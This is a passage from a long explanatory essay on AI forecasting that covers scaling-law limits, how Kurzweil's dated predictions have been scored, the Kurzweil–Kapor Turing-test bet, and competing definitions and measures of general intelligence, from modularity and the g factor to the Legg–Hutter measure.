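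Under the scaling law, if the amount of data D stops growing, B/D^β stops shrinking, and a bigger network reduces only the term that depends on network size. In the corrected fit, an infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's data would still have a loss of 1.89, slightly worse than the model with ten times the size and ten times the data. Developers have got around a shortage of data partly by paying experts to write material and partly by letting models generate their own practice in mathematics and programming. Both work well where answers are easy to check, but it is unclear how much they help elsewhere.

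Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks text is the wrong material for AI to learn from. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or around 10^14 bytes in total. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and the child has learned how objects move and what people can do with them. He wants systems that learn to predict the physical world and use those predictions to plan. But the comparison also suggests that vision could supply much more training data, which could equally support the case for scaling. It is a stronger objection to language models, though many of them now train on images and video too.

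LeCun has also argued that models which produce one token at a time must fail at long tasks. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off the right path, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. At e = 0.001, an answer of 10,000 tokens would almost never be right. The algebra is correct, but it applies only if a model can't recover from a mistake. Models often recover when they write a program, run it and read the error message, and time horizons of many hours would be nearly impossible if they couldn't.

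The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that the curves are real and argues that they show how many resources progress takes. In an early scaling law from OpenAI, loss falls as the 0.05th power of training compute, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The factor of 50 above is far smaller because it is for halving only the part of the loss above the floor. Either way, steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Ord doesn't think this makes scaling useless, but he thinks people should stop treating a smooth curve as a sign that progress takes few resources.

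Ord argues that reinforcement learning provides much less information than text prediction for the same amount of computing, by a factor of up to a million. A model predicting text gets feedback on every token, while a model attempting a long task may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. The early gains added little to the cost of training only because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes one per cent of the training budget, increasing it a hundredfold only doubles the total, but the next hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about 50.

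People who expect the trends to hold can point out that similar warnings came before each recent advance. When text prediction became more expensive to improve, reasoning models appeared, and *METR Time Horizons* notes that they brought large gains for a small fraction of total training compute. METR's investigators at Anthropic saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, although Infobae reports that they lacked confidence in this conclusion. This is a good reply to anyone who predicts an imminent halt, but it relies on researchers continuing to find new methods, which Sutskever says they will have to do.

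*METR Time Horizons* lists three possibilities: models max out the benchmarks without reaching AGI, the fast pace of progress is temporary, or AGI arrives in the late 2020s. Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls near the end of the period in which companies can still multiply their spending every year. If larger budgets lead to AGI, they are more likely to do so by about 2029 than in the years just after, when training compute would grow more slowly and each further gain would take longer.

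## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have been scored

Scoring a prediction fairly requires a date, a threshold that separates success from failure, and a judge with no stake in the result. One of Kurzweil's early predictions had all three. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. Deep Blue did so in 1997, and the winner was clear from the rules of chess. Most of his later predictions also have dates, but their thresholds are often words like "common" or "most".

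The roboticist Rodney Brooks dated his predictions more carefully. Each prediction in the list he published in January 2018 has a "by" date, a "no earlier than" date or both (Brooks, 2020, *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*). He marked anything he didn't expect before 2050 "not in my lifetime". A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong if the event comes too soon, whereas "by 2029" is wrong only if the event comes late.

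### Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' scores

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short statements. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total. РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) repeats this figure as Kurzweil's claim about his predictions in general.

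Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category covers predictions that he thought were only a few years from coming true. He justified this by saying that the book had specified decades, not years. This rule is generous for a ten-year forecast, since an event that arrives three years late is off by 30 per cent. The number of predictions also varies between his counts. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count of 108 predictions in the same book, of which he rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent altogether.

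Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited the volunteers online. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine did. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, and together they made 531 assessments. One volunteer assessed all 172, but giving each volunteer equal weight hardly changed the totals.

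*Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* gives the volunteers' instructions. Kurzweil got two extra years, so a statement counted as true if it was true by 2011. The volunteers had to interpret words like "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have. They weren't to give him the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous, but they didn't mark down predictions that seemed obvious.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the percentages. The columns below don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

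| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The volunteers judged 42 per cent of the ten-year predictions, which were for 2009, at least weakly true, but only 24 per cent of the twenty-year ones. A separate group, on a website where volunteers earned points for good works, judged the 2009 predictions more harshly, rating 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false. Their result is less reliable because they could choose which predictions to assess.

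Some of Kurzweil's worst predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality. For example, he expected that an artificial environment people could feel all around them would be "widely available and fully convincing". A commenter on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation. If that is right, his overall score may understate how reliable his AI forecast is.

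A score of 42 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Random guesses about roads, clothes and wars ten years ahead would nearly always be wrong, while safe statements could score close to 100 per cent. The predictions also depend on each other, so slow progress in displays, for example, would make a whole group of them wrong. The best comparison would be with other people's answers from 1999. One reader remembered noting in the book's margins, while in high school, which predictions seemed right, and hoped to find the copy. Armstrong considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

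### Why the totals differ

Four predictions about 2009 show how the scoring rules affect the result. Under the strict rule here, words mean what a reader in 1999 would have understood by them. The lenient rule allows any meaning that fits the wording.

| Prediction for 2009 | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" | True | True |
| "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" | False | False |
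| "Most portable computers will not have keyboards" | False | True |
| Personal computers are "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" | False | True |

Kurzweil scores one out of four under the strict rule and three out of four under the lenient one. The two statements about roads come from a single passage, and one of Armstrong's volunteers asked why they were counted separately. If they are counted as one prediction that is true only when both parts are true, the scores become zero out of three and two out of three. Scores for the same passages can therefore range from 0 to 75 per cent, even when everyone agrees about the facts.

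Kurzweil defends the lenient reading of the last two. He says most portable computers have no keyboard if the term includes music players, cameras and phones. This is fairly reasonable, because the prediction was about devices that make phone calls and access the Web. His case for clothing and jewellery is weaker. It relies partly on devices carried in shirt pockets or clipped to blouses, which few readers in 1999 would have called embedded.

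Kurzweil also complains that critics pick out his failures, and mentions one who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones. Armstrong's random order avoids this problem. But some failures are hard to explain away. The New Atlantis, discussing a critical review by Alex Knapp of Forbes, singles out the claim that advances in computing would have "resulted in continued economic expansion". In 2009 the United States was in its deepest recession since the 1930s, though a lenient judge could point out that the economy was larger than in 1999.

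### The $1,000 brain

Kurzweil has changed one of the dates most relevant to AI. *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019* quotes his 1999 book as predicting that a $1,000 device in 2019 would be "approximately equal to the computational ability of the human brain". His later curve reaches that point in 2023. On that curve, $1,000 buys about 5.5 × 10^14 calculations per second in 2019, an eighteenth of what he thought a brain needs. However, the timetable in his 2005 book still has personal computers matching the brain by about 2020.

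Both hardware dates were too early. In 1999 Kurzweil expected affordable hardware in 2019 and a machine that passes the Turing test ten years later, in 2029. He later moved the hardware date to 2023 but kept 2029 for the Turing test. If he had calculated the second date by adding a fixed time for writing the software to the first, it would have moved to 2033. His date for AI therefore depends heavily on his judgement about software, which his graphs of computing prices don't show.

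### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

A bet gives the 2029 prediction a threshold and judges. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first bet run by Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation. *Bet 1* lists the stakes as $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

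In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) insisted that a machine would have to communicate at least as competently as a person. His main argument was that people learn mostly from experience, so he doubted that a machine could acquire the necessary knowledge by reading, as Kurzweil expected.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. A committee with one member for each side and a third in between chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and with each foil for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The candidates may invent their life stories. The computer then has to pass two tests:

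- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the foils.

The second test is harder than it looks, because even a perfect imitator would pass both tests only 56 per cent of the time. This assumes that the judges, unable to tell the machine from the humans, rank the candidates at random, and that each judge labels the lowest-ranked one a machine. The machine passes both tests if at least two of the three judges put it in the upper half, which has a probability of 1/2. It can also pass with a median rank of second from the bottom, provided that one foil is in the upper half of all three judges' rankings and each of the other two is there only once. This adds 1/16, for a total of 9/16.

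The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't say how many the computer has to pass. With three trials, the perfect imitator would succeed 92 per cent of the time if it had to pass at least one, 59 per cent if it had to pass at least two, and 18 per cent if it had to pass all three. The committee will have to choose the number, preferably before anyone knows the results.

Kurzweil rejected a 2014 claim that a program had passed a Turing test. The organisers of a contest had announced that Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, passed a test based on five-minute chats. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil published a conversation with the program, found it lacking, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

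### Short tests and long ones

Controlled experiments have since provided much better evidence. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then choose which one was human. Participants guessing at random would choose the program 50 per cent of the time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reports that participants in the study chose Meta's Llama-3.1, given the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the humans' result.

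This counts as passing a short Turing test, but such a test is much easier than Kapor's. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns people's statements into questions, convinced 23 per cent of participants, while GPT-4o, which is far more capable, convinced 21 per cent. Participants' judgments after five minutes therefore seem to depend a lot on tone and very little on what the program can do.

Two hours gives a judge time to teach the candidate a new game, return to an earlier remark, or ask for an opinion and then argue with it. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that models also passed as human in 15-minute conversations, so the result doesn't depend on stopping after five minutes, but two hours is still eight times longer than 15 minutes. Kapor's judges can also prepare, and the committee may choose people who know how language models usually fail.

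The bet remains open. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asks whether Kurzweil will win it. In October 2025, the 525 participants put the chance at 85 per cent. Their forecast covers both whether an AI will be able to pass and whether somebody will organise a formal session before the end of 2029, though the rules provide for a final one that year.

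### 2029 beside other forecasts

Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reports that he thinks this date may be conservative. РИА Новости describes AGI as a further step, a computer that can do any job or task better and faster than people.

Passing the Turing test is a very different threshold from doing every job. A machine that could hold a convincing two-hour conversation but couldn't run a small business would meet only the first. Kurzweil's date is most clearly defined in the bet. Scoring it as a forecast of AGI that can do every job would require a different judge and test.

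Many forecasters now expect an AI to pass the Turing test around the time Kurzweil predicted. Metaculus (2022) collects forecasts of when an AI will first pass a long, adversarial Turing test with informed judges. In October 2025 the median forecast was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. On a related question, 41 forecasters expected AGI about 1.3 years after a machine passed an easier Turing test, so they didn't think passing that test was the same as AGI.

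Predicted dates for human-level AI depend at least as much on how it is defined as on who is forecasting. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116, although a machine able to do every task could presumably do every job. The survey is several years old, and many of the researchers would probably give earlier dates today, but a 69-year gap between the answers to such similar questions is a reason not to compare forecasts by date alone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concentrates on when AI will be able to do all the programming at an AI company, which could happen well before a machine can do everything a person can.

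Critics sometimes explain Kurzweil's dates by his age. According to the Maes–Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, people tend to predict that wonderful technologies will arrive just before their own expected deaths. Kurzweil seems to fit this pattern quite well. He will be 81 in 2029, and he expects medicine by then to add a year of life expectancy for every year that passes.

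In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared the dates in a collection of AI forecasts with the forecasters' expected lifetimes and found no sign that forecasters as a group choose dates to fit their lifetimes. Many people put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. The paper also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Her correction doesn't concern the lifetime comparison. A forecaster's hopes are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they can't show that it is wrong.

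Kurzweil deserves credit for keeping his date for human-level AI fixed at 2029. That was thirty years away in 1999 and is now about three years away, so his prediction could soon be proved wrong, which could never happen to a forecast that always put AI twenty years ahead.

### What a correct date would show

A predicted event can happen on time for reasons the forecaster didn't foresee. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place at a distance. This was false in 2019 but looked true for much of 2020 because of the pandemic. The change did require the technology, so he was partly right about the cause, but his reasoning gave no grounds for expecting it in 2020.

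Something similar may be true of his prediction for 2029. Computing power per dollar has fallen far behind his curve, and the software came mostly from training on text instead of from copying the brain. If a machine passes Kapor's test by then, it will probably have trained on chips worth billions of dollars. Companies' spending would have made up for hardware that cost more than he expected, and his model gave no reason to think the two would offset each other so closely.

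A defender could reply that an exponential forecast can be roughly right despite large errors in its assumptions, and that Kurzweil had also mentioned machines learning by reading. This is a good defence of the broad claim that growth in computing would bring human-level AI within decades, when many of his colleagues expected it to take a century. A success in 2029 would support that claim quite strongly. But it would provide little evidence for any one of his premises, since the date could be right even if most of them were wrong. In particular, it wouldn't show whether engineers can reach general intelligence by combining narrow programs, because the machine that passed might have been built in a different way.

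If a machine first passed the Turing test in 2031, Kapor would win the bet. Kurzweil could still call his prediction "essentially correct", and the phrase would be fairer this time, because two years is a small error for a forecast made 32 years earlier.

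## What it means for intelligence to be many narrow abilities

People who call intelligence a collection of narrow abilities can mean different things. Some mean that a mind consists of specialised parts. Others mean that intelligence can only be measured by combining results from many kinds of task, and a few mean that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in people. Kurzweil's fourth premise depends on the claim about parts, because he expects engineers to reach a general machine by building specialised parts and joining them. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on how many tests it takes to measure intelligence.

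When a machine will have all the abilities that make up human intelligence depends on how hard each one is and whether progress on one helps with the others, as well as on how many there are. In Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield argues against Kurzweil's date partly on the grounds that people have several kinds of intelligence, including logical, emotional and social intelligence. Kurzweil could accept that premise. O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, quotes him as saying that people's remaining advantage over computers is in emotional intelligence, such as being funny or expressing love convincingly.

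### Minds with specialised parts

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, or "agents", none of which is intelligent. His main example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on others that choose a place, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies on agents that find a block, grasp it and put it down. Builder itself contains no knowledge of blocks. Minsky thought that intelligence came from the variety of such agents, not from any single principle. The book sketches how unintelligent parts could produce intelligent behaviour, but few of its sketches make testable predictions.

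The philosopher Jerry Fodor limited the idea to perception. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he described modules as fast, automatic systems that handle one kind of input and can't use the rest of what a person knows. Optical illusions are good evidence for this. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards, even to someone who has just measured them.

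Fodor argued that reasoning can't work this way, because any fact may turn out to be relevant to any question. A juror who wonders whether a witness is lying may need to know about bus timetables, the weather or the symptoms of diabetes. A module without access to most of the juror's knowledge would miss the decisive fact. If Fodor is right, building a module for every sense and skill would still leave out the part of the mind that makes intelligence general.

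Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, extended the idea of mental modules to reasoning. Kurzweil's phrase about a "massively modular" brain refers to this school. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. People have to pick the cards that could break the rule. The answer is E and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter get it right. About three quarters do when the rule concerns a benefit people have to earn or qualify for, such as drinking beer only if they are old enough. Cosmides got similar results with unfamiliar rules about an invented tribe, and concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats.

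Other psychologists have improved performance on versions without cheating by making the possible exception easier to notice, so the difference may come from how people understand the question. Cosmides and Tooby also argue on theoretical grounds that a learner with no built-in guidance would need far too much trial and error to discover how to choose both food and mates well, because good choices of each have almost nothing in common. This is a good reason to expect some innate preferences, but those preferences could guide a general learner without a separate reasoning system for each problem.

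Fodor replied in 2000 that a cheat detector is useful only if it receives the right cases. Something first has to recognise, from everything a person sees and hears, that a situation involves an exchange of favours, and whatever does this is less specialised than the detector. Defenders of massive modularity answer that many modules could receive the same information and compete to respond. In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), the philosopher Peter Carruthers also weakened the definition, so that a module is any separable part with its own function, even if it can draw on information from elsewhere. This version is much easier to believe, but it is poor evidence that engineers can build the parts separately, because the parts may depend on each other for information.

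The psychologist Howard Gardner divided the mind into much larger units. *Frames of Mind* (1983) lists seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He relied partly on evidence from brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare the rest, and from prodigies with one exceptional talent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite him for the view that people have no all-purpose mechanism for processing information, only a readiness for particular operations.

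### Kurzweil's single algorithm

Kurzweil's theory of the mind changed after 2005. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he argued that the neocortex, the large outer layer of the brain, contains about 300 million copies of one small circuit. "It all runs the same algorithm," he told O'Keefe, and he acknowledged that this contradicted much of neuroscience. Each circuit has about 100 neurons and learns to recognise one pattern. The circuits form a hierarchy. In reading, for example, some recognise strokes, others combine the strokes into letters, and others combine the letters into words. Signals also travel downwards, which helps a reader identify a smudged letter from the rest of the word.

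Kurzweil calls these circuits modules, but they all start with the same design and differ only in what they learn. The modules in his 2005 appendix are those of evolutionary psychologists, who describe many different devices, each with a design suited to one problem.

Some experiments support him. When researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, much as the visual area does. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual area becomes active when they read Braille. Neither result shows that the algorithm is identical everywhere, and some regions specialise in the same way in almost everyone. For example, damage to a particular area often leaves people unable to recognise faces.

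The two views are partly compatible. Kurzweil puts the neocortex at 80 per cent of the human brain, so the rest could still contain specialised devices, and uniform circuits could become specialised through learning. But the brain would then no longer support his fourth premise as it did in 2005, because if evolution reached human intelligence by repeating one general circuit, it didn't do so by accumulating different specialised ones. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that language, art and science became possible when humans evolved more neocortex, an increase in quantity that produced a "qualitative leap". That account supports enlarging a general learner rather than combining narrow programs.

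### Whether the g factor refutes modularity

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which seems strange if the mind consists of separate abilities. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and explained it by a general factor, g. Researchers find g with factor analysis, a method for identifying a few hidden quantities that could produce the correlations. In a varied set of tests, g typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in people's scores.

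In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that such a factor can appear without any general faculty. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small abilities that are independent of each other, so that being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and a person's score is the sum of those abilities. One test uses 300 and another uses 400. On average they share

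1,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 120 abilities.

If the abilities all vary equally between people, the correlation between the two tests is the number of shared abilities divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

120 / √(300 × 400) = √(0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.35

The correlation of √(0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.35 is realistic for two mental tests. It also has the structure that Spearman's theory requires. If two tests have only g in common, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with g. In Thomson's model, the correlation is the product of √0.3 ≈ 0.55 and √0.4 ≈ 0.63, which are also the two tests' correlations with a person's total over all 1,000 abilities. A researcher who analysed the scores would find a g factor, but it would be a sum of independent abilities, not a mechanism that a surgeon could damage or an engineer could copy.

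The g factor is therefore compatible with modularity, but it counts against some versions of it. Thomson's tests correlate only because each uses hundreds of abilities, many of which it shares with other tests. If every test used its own module and the modules varied independently, the correlations would be zero. Gardner's theory comes close to this. In 2006 Beth Visser and colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of his intelligences, including an eighth he added later. The tests of purely cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and spatial reasoning, correlated substantially with g. The tests of music and bodily skill correlated with it much less.

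A general faculty could still exist. Certain areas at the front and sides of the brain become active during difficult tasks of nearly every kind, and damage to them lowers scores on reasoning tests. Han van der Maas and colleagues offered another explanation in 2006, that abilities start out independent but help each other develop. For instance, a child who reads well learns more mathematics from books. All these accounts predict positive correlations, so we can't tell from the correlations alone which is right.

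The account in which abilities help each other is the most relevant to Kurzweil's fourth premise. If it is correct, part of what looks like general intelligence arises because the abilities develop together in one mind. Narrow programs that different companies finish separately and combine later would not have developed together in this way.

Any study of g is also limited in what it can show, because g describes how people differ from one another. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, g would disappear from the statistics, but people could still learn languages and repair bicycles.

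### General factors in language models

Researchers have applied the same statistics to AI, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. In 2023 David Ilić analysed two public collections of scores, one covering 1,232 language models and the other 88. He found a single factor that accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, far more than g does in people. He and the psychologist Gilles Gignac then studied 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They again found a general factor, plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks but found that three factors fitted better than one, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

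The disagreement is unsurprising because the number of factors depends on which models and tests researchers include. A large general factor can easily be explained by the enormous variation in language models' size and training. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which a variety of abilities rise with training compute. Similarly, if a researcher tested children aged 3 to 15 together, vocabulary, arithmetic and even shoe size would correlate strongly because all of them increase with age. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of the same few originals, so 1,232 models provide much less evidence than 1,232 unrelated people would.

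Because language models' scores rise and fall together this closely, a single number such as the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts a model's results fairly well. It might predict very little about a system that was developed differently, such as Deep Blue, which would score at the top on a chess test and at the bottom on all the others.

The correlations don't show whether a network contains specialised parts. A general factor would appear if a single mechanism improved with training compute, or if a thousand separate mechanisms all did.

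### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the theory's three levels: general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities and senses such as touch and smell, group the rest into ten domains worth ten points each, and require a score of 100 for AGI.

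| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so the table is out of date, but it still shows what a total score can hide. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI with a kind of amnesia, unable to form lasting memories, could still score 90 in total. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

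If the weakest part limits an engine, then adding up the parts is a strange way to measure its power. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes this criticism and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages, and p determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores count for more. Fourati gives GPT-5 a score of 58 per cent at p = 1, one point higher than in the table, and 50 per cent at p = 0.5. The score falls to 16 per cent at p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the scores), and to zero at p = −1.

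Even the score of 16 depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the true result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. Making that number a hundred times larger, though still tiny, would raise GPT-5's score from 16 to about 25. Raising the memory score from 0 to 30 per cent, as Fourati does for a hypothetical successor, would add three points to the ordinary average but lift the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

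This illustrates an argument by Chilson and Schwitzgebel. They argue that if a Model X assigns a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be an equally plausible Model Y that gives a very different result. Fourati can defend a low p by arguing that abilities depend on one another, which seems reasonable for memory. But nobody has shown that 0 is more accurate than 0.5, and changing p from 0 to 0.5 raises the result from 16 to 50 per cent.

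The ranking of the two models is much more reliable than their scores, because GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every row and no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Weights can decide the ranking only when each system is better at something, which is nearly always the case when people are compared with machines. Suppose system A scores 90 and 20 on two tasks and system B scores 50 on both. With equal weights A leads by 55 to 50, but if the second task counts for 60 per cent, B leads by 50 to 48.

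### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg, who later co-founded Google DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions, such as a game of chess, a maze or a slot machine. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum includes every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

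The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment μ, where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about one millionth.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its fifth value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. An agent that expects simple rules will do well under the Legg–Hutter measure because simple environments count for more.

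Deep Blue scores very low. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is only one environment and has a tiny weight. If the shortest description of chess took 500 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−500) to the score. In a much simpler game from the paper, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. If that game took 20 bits to describe, an agent that earned half the available reward would gain 2^(−21), more than 10^144 times as much. A short program that keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed would therefore easily outscore Deep Blue.

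The measure doesn't restrict how an agent works inside. A thousand specialised programs with a perfect switch between them would score as highly as a single learning program that earned the same rewards. In this sense, narrow abilities add up to general intelligence. But each program covers only the environments it was made for, and there are infinitely many environments, so a collection that can't learn will always leave out almost all of them.

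*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two objections to the formula. One is that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments that take fewer than 100 bits to describe, although almost all environments take more. This may be overstated, because the number of complex environments grows almost as fast as their weights shrink. Each has a negligible weight, but together they could still matter.

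The other objection is harder to answer. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. If a language had a three-bit instruction meaning "play chess", chess would have a weight of 1/8 and Deep Blue would be one of the most intelligent agents in existence. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable language. But even 30 bits can change a weight by a factor of a billion. So although the formula is a precise definition of general intelligence, somebody still has to choose the weights by deciding which languages are reasonable. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

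### LeCun, Hassabis and the limits of generality

Yann LeCun denies that general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes his public argument with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. LeCun said in a podcast that people think their intelligence is general only because they can't see what they are unable to do. He gave the example of chess, where playing well requires searching through a huge number of possible moves. People don't have enough memory for this, so machines beat them easily.

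Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well at every problem. Hassabis agreed that a finite system can't do this and has to specialise to some extent in the problems it meets. He called a system general if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, as a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation, and Hassabis considers brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess, since people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

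The limitation that Hassabis conceded comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search methods in 1997. Every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. In prediction, for example, a program might see the first four digits of a string of 0s and 1s and have to predict the fifth. There are 32 possible strings. For each four-digit beginning, one string ends in 0 and one in 1, so every prediction rule is right in exactly 16 cases, whether it continues obvious patterns or always breaks them.

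The theorem counts all problems equally, and most possible problems have no pattern. If some problems are more common than others, some methods do better on average. The Legg–Hutter weights, for example, favour methods that look for simple patterns. So the theorem rules out a method that is best at everything, but not one that can learn nearly every regularity people are likely to meet.

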